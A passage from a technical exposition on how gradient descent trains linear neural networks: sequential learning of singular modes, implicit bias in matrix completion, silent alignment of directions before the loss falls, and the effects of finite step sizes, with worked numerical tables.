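Each plateau below the first occurs near a saddle where some modes are at full strength and the rest are missing. The strongest missing mode grows fastest there, which determines the order in which training reaches the saddles. Saxe and colleagues had already found the staggered curves for aligned starts, and three later papers extended this result in different ways.

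Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, studied two separate layers with the aligned start, measuring time in units that grow with the logarithm of the inverse starting scale. They proved that as the starting scale shrinks, each mode's curve approaches a step function that jumps at a time proportional to 1/σᵢ, where σᵢ is the mode's singular value in the input-output correlation matrix. Between jumps, the network stays at the solution of *reduced-rank regression*, the best linear fit of limited rank, and the allowed rank rises by one at each jump.

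Gidel and colleagues also allowed the inputs to be correlated, as long as the correlations have nearly the same singular vectors as the target. Their error bound grows like exp(ct²) for some constant c, so the permitted mismatch must shrink faster than any power of the starting scale. The theorem therefore allows only slight departures from exact alignment.

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, dropped the alignment and replaced the squared error by any smooth convex function of W. They compared gradient flow with an algorithm they call *Greedy Low-Rank Learning*:

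1. Start with one neuron, very small, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest from zero output.
2. Train until the weights stop moving.
3. If the output is not yet the best possible, add another very small neuron in the direction that now lowers the loss fastest.
4. Train all the neurons together and repeat.

For a fully visible target, the direction in step 3 is the strongest mode still missing. Some older greedy methods also add one rank-one piece at a time, but they keep the pieces fixed and adjust only their coefficients, whereas here the earlier neurons keep changing.

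Li and colleagues proved that the first phase of gradient flow approaches the first phase of this algorithm as the initial weights shrink, if the top eigenvalue at the origin is positive and unique. Once both paths are shifted to the same starting time, the difference is at most a constant times ‖W(0)‖ raised to the power

(μ₁ − μ₂) / (3μ₁ − μ₂)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two largest eigenvalues of the initial error matrix. For eigenvalues 4 and 2 the power is 0.2, so the start has to shrink 100,000-fold to improve the guarantee tenfold.

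For the later phases, they had to assume that the path arrives near each saddle with a large enough component along the next escape direction. Their experiments support this. Over 20 random starts, with a 20-by-20 target of rank 3 and 30% of its entries visible, the gap between gradient descent and the greedy algorithm closed as the initial weights shrank.

Jacot and colleagues introduced the name "saddle-to-saddle" and followed the weights instead of the output. They started from Gaussian weights, which needn't be balanced, and took the limit as the initial size of the weights goes to zero. For two layers, they proved that with probability one the path from the origin becomes, up to a rotation of the hidden neurons, the path of a network with a single hidden neuron. This holds for any twice-differentiable convex loss with a unique strongest direction at the origin. The single-neuron model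 therefore describes the first stage of learning in a wide network that starts from very small weights.

Jacot and colleagues only conjectured the rest of the sequence, in which the network behaves as one with two neurons, then three, and so on. Random weights avoid unlucky directions at the origin, but the proof does not show that the path approaches the next saddle from a favourable side, which Li and colleagues had assumed. Jacot and colleagues suggest that adding a little random noise near each saddle would solve this, though it would change the algorithm.

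For the squared error with a fully visible target, the later steps can be proved without the conjecture. The closed form shows that training passes through the whole sequence of low-rank outputs if the initialization is invertible and the target has distinct nonzero eigenvalues. But the proof depends on the Riccati equation, which no longer holds when entries of the target are missing.

### A target with missing entries

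So far, a network with enough neurons could reach zero loss only at W = M. In *matrix completion*, the loss counts only some of the entries of M. These visible entries act as training data, and the hidden ones act as test data. Many matrices fit the visible entries perfectly. A network with enough neurons can represent all of these matrices, but it will end at one of them, and which one determines how well it predicts the hidden entries.

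The flow keeps its shape. With E for the error on the visible entries and zeros elsewhere,

dW/dt = WE + EW

Near the origin, E is the target with its hidden entries set to zero, and the neurons turn towards E's top eigenvector. After that, E changes in a complicated way because the visible entries constrain the hidden ones only indirectly.

Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient flow from a vanishingly small, full-rank start ends at the perfect fit with the smallest *nuclear norm*, provided that the limit exists and has zero error. The nuclear norm of a matrix is the sum of its singular values. For W = UUᵀ, whose eigenvalues are non-negative, it equals the sum of the squares of all the weights in U. The conjecture is plausible for weights that start near zero, since the perfect fit with the smallest nuclear norm also requires the least total squared weight. It would also explain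 good predictions, because minimising the nuclear norm is a standard way to recover a low-rank matrix from incomplete data.

Experiments tested the idea on 50-by-50 targets. In one, the target had rank 2 and the training data were 300 random weighted sums of its entries, far fewer than the 1,275 numbers that determine a symmetric matrix of this size. Gradient descent with 50 neurons still reconstructed the target well when the initial weights were small, and with the smallest initial weights, the reconstruction's nuclear norm almost matched the minimum.

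Their proof covers measurements whose matrices commute, meaning that the order in which one multiplies them makes no difference. If S is the error matrix E accumulated over time, the solution from W(0) = αI is then

W(t) = α·exp(2S(t))

An eigenvalue of W can stay above zero as α shrinks only if the corresponding eigenvalue of S grows like ½ ln(1/α). No eigenvalue of S can grow faster, or W would diverge. The eigenvalues of W therefore stay above zero only in the directions where S is largest, which is the optimality condition for the smallest nuclear norm.

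When the measurements don't commute, the order of the errors matters, so they no longer simply add up in the exponent. Requiring the measurements to commute excludes most matrix completion problems. Even two visible off-diagonal entries in the same column, together with their mirror images, give measurements that don't commute. We therefore learn little from the theorem about the case that motivated the conjecture.

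### Low norm or low rank

The rival account is that small initial weights favour low rank, because the network adds modes one at a time and stops when it fits the data. When data are plentiful, the two accounts are hard to tell apart, because the fit with the smallest nuclear norm is often also the one with the lowest rank.

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) therefore looked at scarce data in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, completing 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and 10 from varying numbers of entries. With many visible entries, gradient descent approached the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. With few, it reached a solution with a larger nuclear norm but a lower *effective rank* than nuclear-norm minimisation did, and it reconstructed the hidden entries more accurately. Effective rank is a smooth count of the non-negligible singular values. It is 2 for two equal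 singular values and close to 1 if one is much larger than the other.

They also extended the commuting theorem to deeper networks, where it again gives the smallest nuclear norm. Yet in their experiments, extra layers strengthened the preference for low rank. The theorem can't explain this effect because it gives the same result at every depth, so commuting measurements are probably a special case.

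Li and colleagues then found an explicit counterexample. In a symmetric 4-by-4 matrix, the visible entries are 1 at position (1, 3) and a number R > 1 at (1, 4) and (2, 3), together with their mirror images. Two of the many perfect fits are:

| Fit | Rank | Nuclear norm | Norm for R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest nuclear norm | 2 | 4R | 400 |
| vvᵀ with v = (1, R, 1, R) | 1 | 2R² + 2 | 20,002 |

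As the initialization shrinks to zero, gradient flow converges to the second. The first neuron-like phase of training already fits every visible entry, so no error remains to drive the growth of a second mode.

This refutes the conjecture as stated, but for R = 100 it requires an extremely small α. The two largest eigenvalues of the visible matrix, with its missing entries set to zero, are about 100.5 and 99.5. According to the linearised flow, the first mode becomes a hundred times stronger than the second before the weights leave the neighbourhood of the origin only if α is around 10⁻²⁰⁰. With ordinary small weights, the two modes would grow at nearly the same rate. At R = 2, α of about 10⁻⁵ is enough, but the two norms are then 10 and 8, much closer than at R = 100.

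*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) illustrates the conflict between norm and rank with a 2-by-2 matrix. The off-diagonal entries are 1, the lower right entry is 0, and the upper left entry x is hidden. Every perfect fit has rank 2. The nuclear norm is smallest at x = 0, where both singular values are 1. As x grows, one singular value grows and the other shrinks towards zero, so the effective rank approaches 1. At x = 10 the singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1.

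The path depends on the determinant, W₁₁W₂₂ − W₁₂W₂₁. With balanced layers, gradient flow preserves its sign. If it starts positive, W₁₁W₂₂ must remain greater than W₁₂W₂₁, so W₁₁ must grow without limit as training drives W₁₂W₂₁ to 1 and W₂₂ to 0. Every norm then goes to infinity as the loss goes to zero, and the effective rank falls towards its minimum. Many common random initializations give a positive determinant with probability one half, however small the initial weights are. Razin and Cohen proved that the loss converges to zero for two layers that start from a multiple of the identity. For other starts, they rely on simulations.

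In the tied model the determinant is never negative, so no finite matrix fits these data, which explains the escape to infinity. With separate layers, finite fits exist, but the network still moves away from them. The guaranteed minimum norm grows slowly, in proportion to one over the square root of the loss, so a tenfold increase requires a hundredfold reduction in loss. If the lower right entry is a small number ε instead of 0, the hidden entry stays finite, but the theorem still implies that it grows to a size of roughly 1/|ε|.

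The example doesn't strictly contradict the 2017 conjecture, because the conjecture assumes that a finite limit exists. But it rules out the broader hope that some norm, nuclear or otherwise, always describes where training ends. Razin and Cohen propose low rank as the better description. Training can only tend toward low rank, since finding the lowest-rank fit is computationally hard in the worst case, and a greedy path that adds one mode at a time can miss it.

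The tendency toward low rank also depends on small initial weights. Jacot and colleagues trained linear networks to complete a 30-by-30 matrix of rank one from a fifth of its entries. When the initial weights were small, the error on the remaining entries approached zero. When they were large enough to put training in the lazy regime, the learned matrices had almost full rank and predicted the remaining entries no better than a matrix of zeros would.

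### An exact result for two layers

A norm does describe the outcome exactly in one family of problems with many perfect fits. *On the spectral bias of two-layer linear networks* (Varre, Vladarean and colleagues, 2023) studies ordinary regression with no more examples than input dimensions. Each example includes all its outputs, so what the data lack is coverage of some input directions, not individual entries of a matrix. The input weights V start as a matrix with perpendicular rows, one for each input, each of squared length 2γ. The output weights U start at zero, so the layers are imbalanced, and γ sets the initialisation scale.

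For every γ > 0, gradient flow converges to a perfect fit, and the product VUᵀ is the fit with the smallest sum of squared entries. The scale has no effect on the function that the network learns. It does affect the weights, which minimise

½‖U‖² + ½‖V‖² − γ ln det(VVᵀ)

among all weights that fit the data. The last term favours input weights spread over many directions. When γ is small, this term matters little and the network uses only the directions it needs.

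The singular values of V show the difference. For a network with k outputs and more inputs than outputs, let σᵢ be the singular values of the learned product. Then V ends with the singular values

√(√(σᵢ² + γ²) + γ) for the first k, and √(2γ) for the others

If σᵢ = 1 and γ = 0.0001, these are about 1.00 and 0.014, so the hidden layer is nearly rank k. If γ = 1, they are 1.55 and 1.41, so the singular values in the learned directions are only slightly larger than the rest. Varre and colleagues observed the nearly low-rank result in a network with 200 hidden neurons, ten inputs, three outputs and five training examples. With a small initialization, only three singular values were significant at the end of training, and a small Gaussian initialization gave a similar result.

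The theorem is equally consistent with the norm account and the rank account. In this kind of regression, any other perfect fit equals the smallest one plus a perpendicular term, which can't reduce the rank or any singular value. The same matrix therefore has the lowest rank and the smallest nuclear norm. For whitened inputs and small γ, the modes are also learned in the familiar order, strongest first, with mode i appearing at about ln(1/γ)/(2σᵢ). Sequential learning is thus compatible with a minimum-norm endpoint, and the two conflict only when the data allow a choice between a fit with lower rank and one with lower norm.

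## Directions settle before the loss falls

The loss falls in steps as modes grow, but the weights turn towards each mode before it grows. If the initial weights are small enough, most of this turning happens before the loss falls, an effect called silent alignment.

Directions settle first because the loss is almost quadratic near the origin. In "Closed-form dynamics beyond quadratics", a March 2026 post on the *Machine Learning Research Blog*, Francis Bach starts from the fact that gradient methods treat each eigenspace of a quadratic function's Hessian independently. Each component therefore grows on its own while the weights are small. As the exact path of the single neuron showed, the gaps between eigenvalues determine how fast the weights change direction, and the initialisation scale affects only how long the output takes to reach a visible size.

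### One neuron at two scales

Take eigenvalues 2 and 1 again, and start both components at either 0.001 or 0.000001:

| t | Angle between v and q₁ | L/L(origin), start 0.001 | L/L(origin), start 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45° | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 20° | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 7.7° | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 2.9° | 0.884 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 1.0° | 0.227 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.4° | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| 6 | 0.1° | 0.200 | 0.979 |
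| 7 | 0.05° | 0.200 | 0.469 |
| 8 | 0.02° | 0.200 | 0.200 |

The angle is the same in both runs, but the smaller start delays the drop in the loss by ln(1000)/2, or about 3.5 units of time. With the larger start, the loss has fallen by 1% at t = 2.36, when the neuron is within 5.4 degrees of its final direction. With the smaller start, it has fallen by 1% at t = 5.81, when the neuron is within 0.2 degrees. The loss is never exactly constant, but at t = 2 in the run with the smaller start it has fallen by only about two parts in a billion, which is less than single-precision arithmetic can resolve.

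Alignment is silent only if it finishes before the neuron grows. If the two components start equal, c₂/c₁ falls to a tenth by the time the neuron is near full size when the starting components are about

10^(−λ₁/(λ₁ − λ₂))

For eigenvalues 2 and 1, the formula gives 0.01, which is an ordinary initialisation. With components of 0.1, the neuron is still 14 degrees from q₁ when the first mode reaches half strength. For eigenvalues 2 and 1.9, the formula gives 10⁻²⁰, so two nearly equal modes will usually still be mixed when the loss falls.

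### The kernel analysis that gave the effect its name

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, coined the term "silent alignment" and gave the first analysis of it under that name. They credit Stöger and Soltanolkotabi with finding a similar early phase in low-rank matrix recovery. They followed the neural tangent kernel instead of the weights. For white inputs, one output and a target λβ, where β has length one, the kernel is

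K(x, x′) = xᵀVVᵀx′ + ‖u‖² xᵀx′

Here V holds the input weights and u the output weights. After a time of about 1/λ, the weights' growth along β outweighs their starting values, and the kernel becomes proportional to xᵀ(ββᵀ + I)x′, which is twice as large along β as in any perpendicular direction. The kernel then grows without changing shape for the rest of training. The output becomes sizeable only after a time of order (1/λ) ln(λ/w²), where w is the size of the starting weights.

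A network can learn features, as in rich learning, and still be equivalent to a kernel method. Kernel regression predicts from a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, as measured by a kernel. A lazy network ends up computing the same function as kernel regression with its initial kernel. Multiplying a kernel by a constant changes the speed of training but not the function learned. So a network whose kernel changes only in scale once the output starts to grow should match kernel regression with its *final* kernel, with an error that vanishes as the initial weights shrink.

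Nonlinear networks test this better than linear ones, because in a linear network with one output, the kernel at any point on the training path gives the same regression solution. Atanasov and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones. The overlap between the kernel and the labels levelled off at around t = 50, but the loss only began to change at around t = 300. Regression with the final kernel, but not the initial one, reproduced the network's predictions on test images.

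With several outputs, the slowest alignment has to finish before the strongest mode grows. For a two-layer network, Atanasov and colleagues write this as

1/σ_min ≪ (1/σ_max) ln(σ_max/w²)

where σ_min and σ_max are the target's smallest and largest nonzero singular values. If these are 0.5 and 4, w must be far below 0.04. The derivation favours transparency over rigour, and its main case has a single mode, so it leaves open what happens when a large number of modes align and grow together.

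### Random weights in high dimension

Martin, Bach and Biroli answered this in October 2026, in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*. Their network has separate layers and white inputs, and the numbers of inputs, outputs and hidden neurons grow in proportion to one another. The number of modes in the target grows too, and their singular values fill out a continuous distribution. The output weights start at zero, and the input weights start at

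V(0) = √(2ρ) R

where R is a random matrix with perpendicular columns of length one, so ρ sets the scale of the squared weights. The imbalance between the layers is then 2ρ times the identity, which makes the stacked equation for the two layers exactly solvable. Martin and colleagues combine this solution with results on large random matrices.

While the weights are small, the flow is dU/dt = MV and dV/dt = MᵀU. Each layer feeds the other, and because U starts at zero, U grows like sinh(σt) along a mode with singular value σ, and V like cosh(σt). At any fixed time, as ρ goes to zero,

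UVᵀ/ρ → 2 sinh(tM) RRᵀ cosh(t(MᵀM)^(1/2))

where sinh and cosh act on the singular values. The output is therefore ρ times a matrix that does not depend on ρ. Its singular vectors keep turning towards those of M as t increases, while the output itself vanishes with ρ and the loss stays at its initial value.

The alignment phase exists because the network has fewer hidden neurons than inputs. With at least as many neurons as inputs, as in the work of Varre and colleagues, RRᵀ can be the identity. The expression above then has the same singular vectors as M from the start, so they don't have to rotate.

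### Which modes the network has learned by a given time

From this start, the strength of a mode grows roughly as ρ·exp(2σt) until it saturates at σ. Now measure time in units of ln(1/ρ), so that t = s ln(1/ρ). The growth law becomes

ρ·exp(2σt) = ρ^(1 − 2σs)

As ρ shrinks, this goes to zero if σ is below 1/(2s) and grows without limit if σ is above it. In the limit, the network has learned every mode with a singular value above

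1/(2s)

and none below it. The threshold falls as training continues, until the network has learned the whole target or used up its hidden neurons. With finitely many modes, this is the sequential learning described earlier, in which each mode appears at s = 1/(2σ).

As at the earlier plateaus, the loss comes from the missing modes, here those with singular values below 1/(2s). In high dimension, the sum over them becomes an integral. If κ* is the fraction of singular values that are nonzero and φ is their density, the loss divided by the number of singular values approaches

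½κ* ∫ x²φ(x) dx, taken from 0 to 1/(2s)

The formula contains only modes that the network has not yet learned. It has no term for modes learned in slightly wrong directions, and Martin and colleagues explain this with an inequality of von Neumann's. The squared distance between two matrices is at least the sum of the squared differences between their ordered singular values, and the two are equal only if the matrices share their singular vectors. On this timescale the squared distance and the sum have the same limit, so misalignment adds nothing to the loss in that limit.

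As an example, suppose that the nonzero singular values are spread evenly between ½ and 2 and that there are enough hidden neurons for all of them. The formula then gives L/L(origin) = (1/s³ − 1)/63 for s between ¼ and 1:

| s | Threshold 1/(2s) | Share of modes learned | L/L(origin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 0% | 1.000 |
| 0.30 | 1.67 | 22% | 0.572 |
| 0.40 | 1.25 | 50% | 0.232 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 67% | 0.111 |
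| 0.75 | 0.67 | 89% | 0.022 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.000 |

The last third of the modes takes half of the training time, measured in s, but accounts for only 11% of the loss. Training time limits the rank of the output until the rank reaches the network's width. If the network had neurons for only half of the modes, the threshold would stop at 1.25 and the loss would stay at 23% of its initial value.

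### From separate steps to a continuous front

The curve in this example has no steps, although each mode still rises at its own time. With n modes, each contributes about 1/n of the loss, so the steps shrink as n grows. They also overlap unless ρ is extremely small. For evenly spaced modes between ½ and 2, the modes near σ = 1 rise one after another only if ρ is below roughly exp(−2.9n), which is about 10⁻¹³ for 10 modes and 10⁻¹²⁷ for 100. Martin and colleagues therefore let the dimension go to infinity before they let ρ go to zero. The jumps from saddle to saddle then merge into a front that moves continuously down the spectrum.

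Their simulations show both regimes. In networks with 24 and 96 inputs, the loss approaches a staircase as ρ decreases. In networks with 500 inputs, 500 outputs and 275 hidden neurons, the distribution of learned singular values is cut off at the moving threshold, and the loss follows the integral formula. These larger runs used ρ = 10⁻⁴⁰, so the columns of the input weight matrix started with a length of about 10⁻²⁰. Such a small start helps because the front becomes sharp only as ρ approaches zero. At time t, the modes between 10% and 90% of full strength span a range of about 2.2/t in singular value. When the threshold passes 1, this range is 0.05 wide for ρ = 10⁻⁴⁰ and 0.24 wide for ρ = 10⁻⁸, so we should expect a blurred front with ordinary small weights.

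Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, had already described a "singular mode detection wave" that sweeps from large to small singular values. They derived it for networks that start with the singular vectors of the training data and so have to learn only the amplitudes. Martin and colleagues obtained the front for networks that start with random directions.

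Lampinen and Ganguli also showed how such a front affects learning from noisy data, using training outputs from a low-rank linear network with random noise added. With equally many inputs and outputs and noise of unit size, the noise alone produces singular values between 0 and 2. Noise inflates a true mode with singular value 2 to 2.5 in the data, so the front reaches it before any of the noise. In the limit of small ρ, stopping between t = 0.2 ln(1/ρ) and t = 0.25 ln(1/ρ) would keep this mode and leave out the noise. The learned directions would still be imperfect, with the product of their overlaps with the true input and output directions equal to 0.75. A true mode with singular value 1 or less cannot be detected in the data, and no stopping time recovers it. The theory of Martin and colleagues covers only the fit to the training data, so by itself it gives no reason to stop early.

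### How fast the directions settle

Martin and colleagues measure misalignment by the squared distance between the projections onto two subspaces, which is zero when the subspaces coincide. For the k strongest modes of a finite network, in the limit of small ρ, it shrinks at least as fast as

exp(−2(σₖ − σₖ₊₁)t)

up to a constant factor. For k = 1 this is the squared angle of the single neuron. In high dimension, neighbouring singular values can be arbitrarily close together, and the outcome depends on the spectrum around the cutoff:

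| What has to align | Spectrum | Misalignment at large t |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest modes, up to a cutoff | Gap of width ε below the cutoff | At most of order exp(−2εt) |
| The strongest modes, up to a cutoff | No gap | At most of order 1/t |
| All learned input directions, more neurons than modes | Smallest nonzero singular value x₀ | exp(−2x₀t), times a power of t |
| All learned directions, fewer neurons than modes | Continuous at the cutoff | Proportional to 1/t |

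The rate is slow because modes whose singular values differ by much less than 1/t have not yet separated by time t. If the spectrum is continuous, the share of modes this close to the cutoff is proportional to 1/t. When there are more neurons than modes, the modes do not compete, and the target's weakest mode sets the rate. The singular value of that mode, σ_min, also appears in the condition of Atanasov and colleagues. The output weights of such a network need no time to align, because they start at zero and their first movement is already confined to the target's output directions.

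Simulations with 500 inputs and outputs test these rates. With 375 neurons and 275 modes, the misalignment curves for different values of ρ collapse onto a single predicted curve when plotted against t, whereas the loss curves collapse when plotted against t/ln(1/ρ). At ρ = 10⁻⁵, the measured distances match the predictions for both the exponential and the 1/t case, down to the limit of numerical precision. For the 150 strongest modes, alignment is exponential when the spectrum has a gap of width 0.2 and follows a power law when the gap is closed, although the proved bounds are not tight. The theoretical curves have no parameters fitted to the simulations.

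The 1/t rate weakens the claim that directions settle before learning begins. If this rate holds until the front starts to move, the misalignment left at that point is of order 1/ln(1/ρ), which only halves when ρ drops from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶. The remaining misalignment is mostly a mixture of modes with nearly equal singular values. Such mixtures hardly affect the loss, as with the single neuron stuck between eigenvalues 2 and 1.99, but a researcher trying to identify individual modes would still find them blended.

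### Similar phases in other models

*Solvable Dynamics of Self-Supervised Word Embeddings and the Emergence of Analogical Reasoning* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) studies models that resemble word2vec, a method that represents each word by a vector learned from which words occur near each other. Training these models near the origin is equivalent to tied matrix factorisation, with a table of co-occurrence statistics as the target. In a model trained on Wikipedia text, the top singular directions aligned with the target's before the loss noticeably fell.

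*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies a nonlinear network that learns to add numbers and keep the remainder. Each neuron's input and output weights form waves, each with a phase and a magnitude. The paper shows that the phases align while the magnitudes are still small. Like the linear theory, it treats the neurons as evolving independently, an approximation that holds only when the weights are tiny.

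Evidence from larger networks is less favourable. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) measured the alignment between the singular vectors of neighbouring layers and found that the top directions aligned weakly shortly after training began, then the alignment became more diffuse. This is not alignment with the target, but in the linear theory with small weights, neighbouring layers align and stay aligned.

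### The loss as a clock

Martin and colleagues conclude that the loss is "a poor clock" for feature learning. In their model, the loss accurately reflects which modes have grown but carries almost no information about direction. Two networks on the same plateau can have losses that match to many decimal places even though one has random weights and the other has nearly settled directions. Atanasov and colleagues find that early alignment already affects how well a network transfers to related tasks, so this difference matters in practice. They also offer an alternative to watching the loss, which is to measure the overlap between the kernel and the labels using only the training data and the current weights.

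The conclusion rests on strong assumptions: very small initial weights, two layers, an imbalance that is a multiple of the identity, and white inputs. White inputs leave a single matrix M, whose spectrum fixes the order of learning in advance. Martin and colleagues expect the early alignment to survive with correlated inputs, because the correlations enter only through terms that are negligible for small weights. But Atanasov and colleagues show that the weights then align with a direction that is generally not the final one, and have to turn again while the loss falls. In that case, the network would still learn features while the loss was flat, but those features would keep changing after the plateau ended.

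Martin and colleagues also see a risk in tuning training by watching the loss. Someone who sees a plateau may raise the step size until the loss changes, and the larger step could disturb the alignment without visibly affecting the loss. They did not test this, and analyzing gradient flow cannot resolve the question because gradient flow has no step size.

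## Finite steps, gradient noise and other optimisers

Gradient flow leaves out three features of ordinary training. Real steps have a finite size, each gradient is usually an estimate from a small batch of examples, and many developers now train large models with optimisers other than gradient descent. For a single neuron, we can still work out most of how each feature affects learning.

### One tied neuron

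Take one tied weight a and a one-mode target λ, so that the loss is ¼(λ − a²)². A step of size η changes the weight by

a → a(1 + η(λ − a²))

The stationary points are still 0 and ±√λ. Near zero, each step multiplies a by 1 + ηλ, slightly less than the factor exp(ηλ) that gradient flow gives over the same time. Near the minimum, each step multiplies the remaining error √λ − a by about 1 − 2ηλ:

| ηλ | Multiplier | Close to the minimum |
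|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | The error halves at each step |
| 0.5 | 0 | The error shrinks to roughly its square |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | The error halves and changes sign |
| 1 | −1 | Borderline |
| 1.1 | −1.2 | The error grows and changes sign |

The minimum is therefore stable only if ηλ is below 1, and the weight approaches it without oscillating only if ηλ is below ½.

Large weights can also make gradient descent diverge. If a² equals λ + 2/η, one step turns a into −a, and if a² is larger, the weight's magnitude grows without limit. A component never changes sign under gradient flow, but a finite step flips its sign whenever a² exceeds λ + 1/η, so a positive weight can end at −√λ.

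For a neuron with several components, the step is

cᵢ → cᵢ(1 + η(λᵢ − ‖v‖²))

The largest curvature at the minimum is 2λ₁, so the strongest mode limits the step size to η < 1/λ₁. The same limit holds for several tied neurons, and it makes weak modes slow to learn. In the earlier example with eigenvalues 4, 2 and 1 and initial weights of 10⁻⁴, η must stay below ¼. The weakest mode's weights then grow by at most 25% per step and need about 41 steps to reach full size, while the strongest mode needs about 14.

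Raising the step size on a plateau disturbs silent alignment, so the weights are less aligned when the loss falls, but the effect is mild for a single tied neuron. While the weights are small, each step multiplies c₂/c₁ by (1 + ηλ₂)/(1 + ηλ₁). With eigenvalues 2 and 1 and equal starting components, gradient flow reduces c₂/c₁ to 0.10 by the time c₁ has grown a hundredfold. With η = 0.4, close to the limit of 0.5, the ratio at that point is 0.14, so the neuron is 8 degrees from q₁ instead of 6.

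### Two separate weights

Gonon, Mușat and colleagues (2026), in *A Phase Portrait of Gradient Descent on a 1-Hidden Linear Neuron*, untie the weights and fit the product xy to 1 with the loss ½(1 − xy)². (For another target λ, replace η by ηλ and measure the weights in units of √λ.) Let n = xy − 1 be the error. One step is

x → x − ηny,  y → y − ηnx

Squaring and subtracting gives an exact rule for the imbalance δ = x² − y², which they call t:

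δ → (1 − η²n²)δ

Gradient flow conserves the imbalance δ. A finite step shrinks it slightly, provided that η|n| is below √2. The reduction per step is of order η², and a fixed time takes about 1/η steps, so the total reduction is of order η and vanishes as the step size goes to zero. It can still add up during a plateau. With n close to −1 and η = 0.1, fifty steps remove about 40% of the imbalance.

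The error follows

n → n − ηn√(δ² + 4(1 + n)²) + η²n²(1 + n)

Close to a minimum, this multiplies n by 1 − η√(δ² + 4). The square root is the *sharpness* of the minimum, meaning the largest curvature of the loss there. It is smallest, at 2, when the weights are balanced. The minimum attracts nearby weights if η times the sharpness is below 2, and it does so without the output repeatedly overshooting the target if this product is below 1. Each step size therefore allows only a limited imbalance:

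| η | Attracts if \|δ\| is below | Attracts without overshooting if \|δ\| is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| 0.2 | 9.8 | 4.6 |
| 0.4 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | none |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | none |
| 1 | none | none |

The two thresholds for the tied weight, ½ and 1, appear again because the balanced minimum is the last one to lose each property.

Gonon and colleagues ran gradient descent for up to 320 steps from a 101 by 101 grid of starting points, with x and y between −3 and 3. The region of starting points from which it converged without crossing the curve xy = 1 disappeared between step sizes η = 0.49 and η = 0.55, and the region from which it converged at all disappeared between η = 0.95 and η = 1.05. Their argument is local, so it identifies the minima that can attract nearby weights, but an earlier phase of training determines which one a run reaches.

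### Why large steps end at flatter minima

Large steps favour balanced weights for two reasons. Imbalanced minima stop attracting, and every step with a nonzero error reduces the imbalance. The following run shows both effects. It uses η = 0.2 and starts at x = 3.5 and y = 0.3, where the output is already within 5% of the target but the nearby minimum is too sharp:

| Step | Output xy | Imbalance δ | Loss | Sharpness of the minimum with this δ |
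|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 12.16 | 0.001 | 12.3 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 12.11 | 0.056 | 12.3 |
| 8 | 1.99 | 11.71 | 0.490 | 11.9 |
| 10 | 2.70 | 10.39 | 1.449 | 10.6 |
| 11 | −0.97 | 9.19 | 1.944 | 9.4 |
| 12 | 2.58 | 7.76 | 1.248 | 8.0 |
| 14 | 1.43 | 6.64 | 0.094 | 6.9 |
| 16 | 1.07 | 6.58 | 0.002 | 6.9 |

The nearby minimum has sharpness 12.3, above the stability limit of 2/η = 10, so the error at first changes sign and grows by almost half at each step. The loss rises to nearly four times its value at the origin. These large errors reduce the imbalance until the sharpness falls below 10, after which the oscillation dies out. The weights settle at a minimum with sharpness 6.9.

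Deep networks often behave differently near the limit. In 2021 Cohen and colleagues reported that full-batch gradient descent on neural networks tends to operate at the *edge of stability*, where the sharpness hovers around 2/η and the loss fluctuates but still falls in the long run. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for the smallest model that also ends training there. A product of four weights, tied in pairs to give the loss ¼(1 − x²y²)², does so, whereas the product of two weights overshoots to much flatter minima, as in the table. They proved that, for small η and a wide range of starts, the four-weight model's final sharpness lies between 2/η − 20η/3 and 2/η.

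If we look only at every second step, the alternating sign disappears and the error changes slowly. With two weights, the error grows while the imbalance is above the stable limit and shrinks once it is below. The imbalance falls throughout, so the weights trace an arc of an ellipse around the borderline minimum, and weights that start further above the limit end further below it. The four-weight model differs only by an additional cubic term, which damps large errors. So the error is already small when the imbalance reaches the limit, and the imbalance stops just below it. Zhu and colleagues found a similar path in a five-layer nonlinear network trained on 50 images, where the final sharpness was 199.97, just under the limit of 2/η = 200. The shallow linear network explains why too sharp a minimum repels the weights, but it is a poor model of training that stays at the edge of stability.

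### The largest step that still converges

In the run above, the nearby minimum loses stability at η = 0.16, but training still converged with η = 0.2. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, found the exact limit for one input, one output and any number of hidden neurons. Let x and y be the vectors of input and output weights, with product p = xᵀy and target λ > 0, and define

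S = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖²,  Q = S + √(S² − 16λ(p − λ))

For almost every start, training reaches a global minimum if η is below the smaller of 1/λ and 8/Q, and does not if η is above it. For a single tied weight, this reproduces the condition a² < λ + 2/η. For the start at (3.5, 0.3), the limit on η is 0.32. Close to any minimum, Q is about twice the sharpness, so 8/Q is about twice the step size at which that minimum loses stability. If η is between these two step sizes, gradient descent leaves the minimum but reaches a flatter one, unless η exceeds 1/λ.

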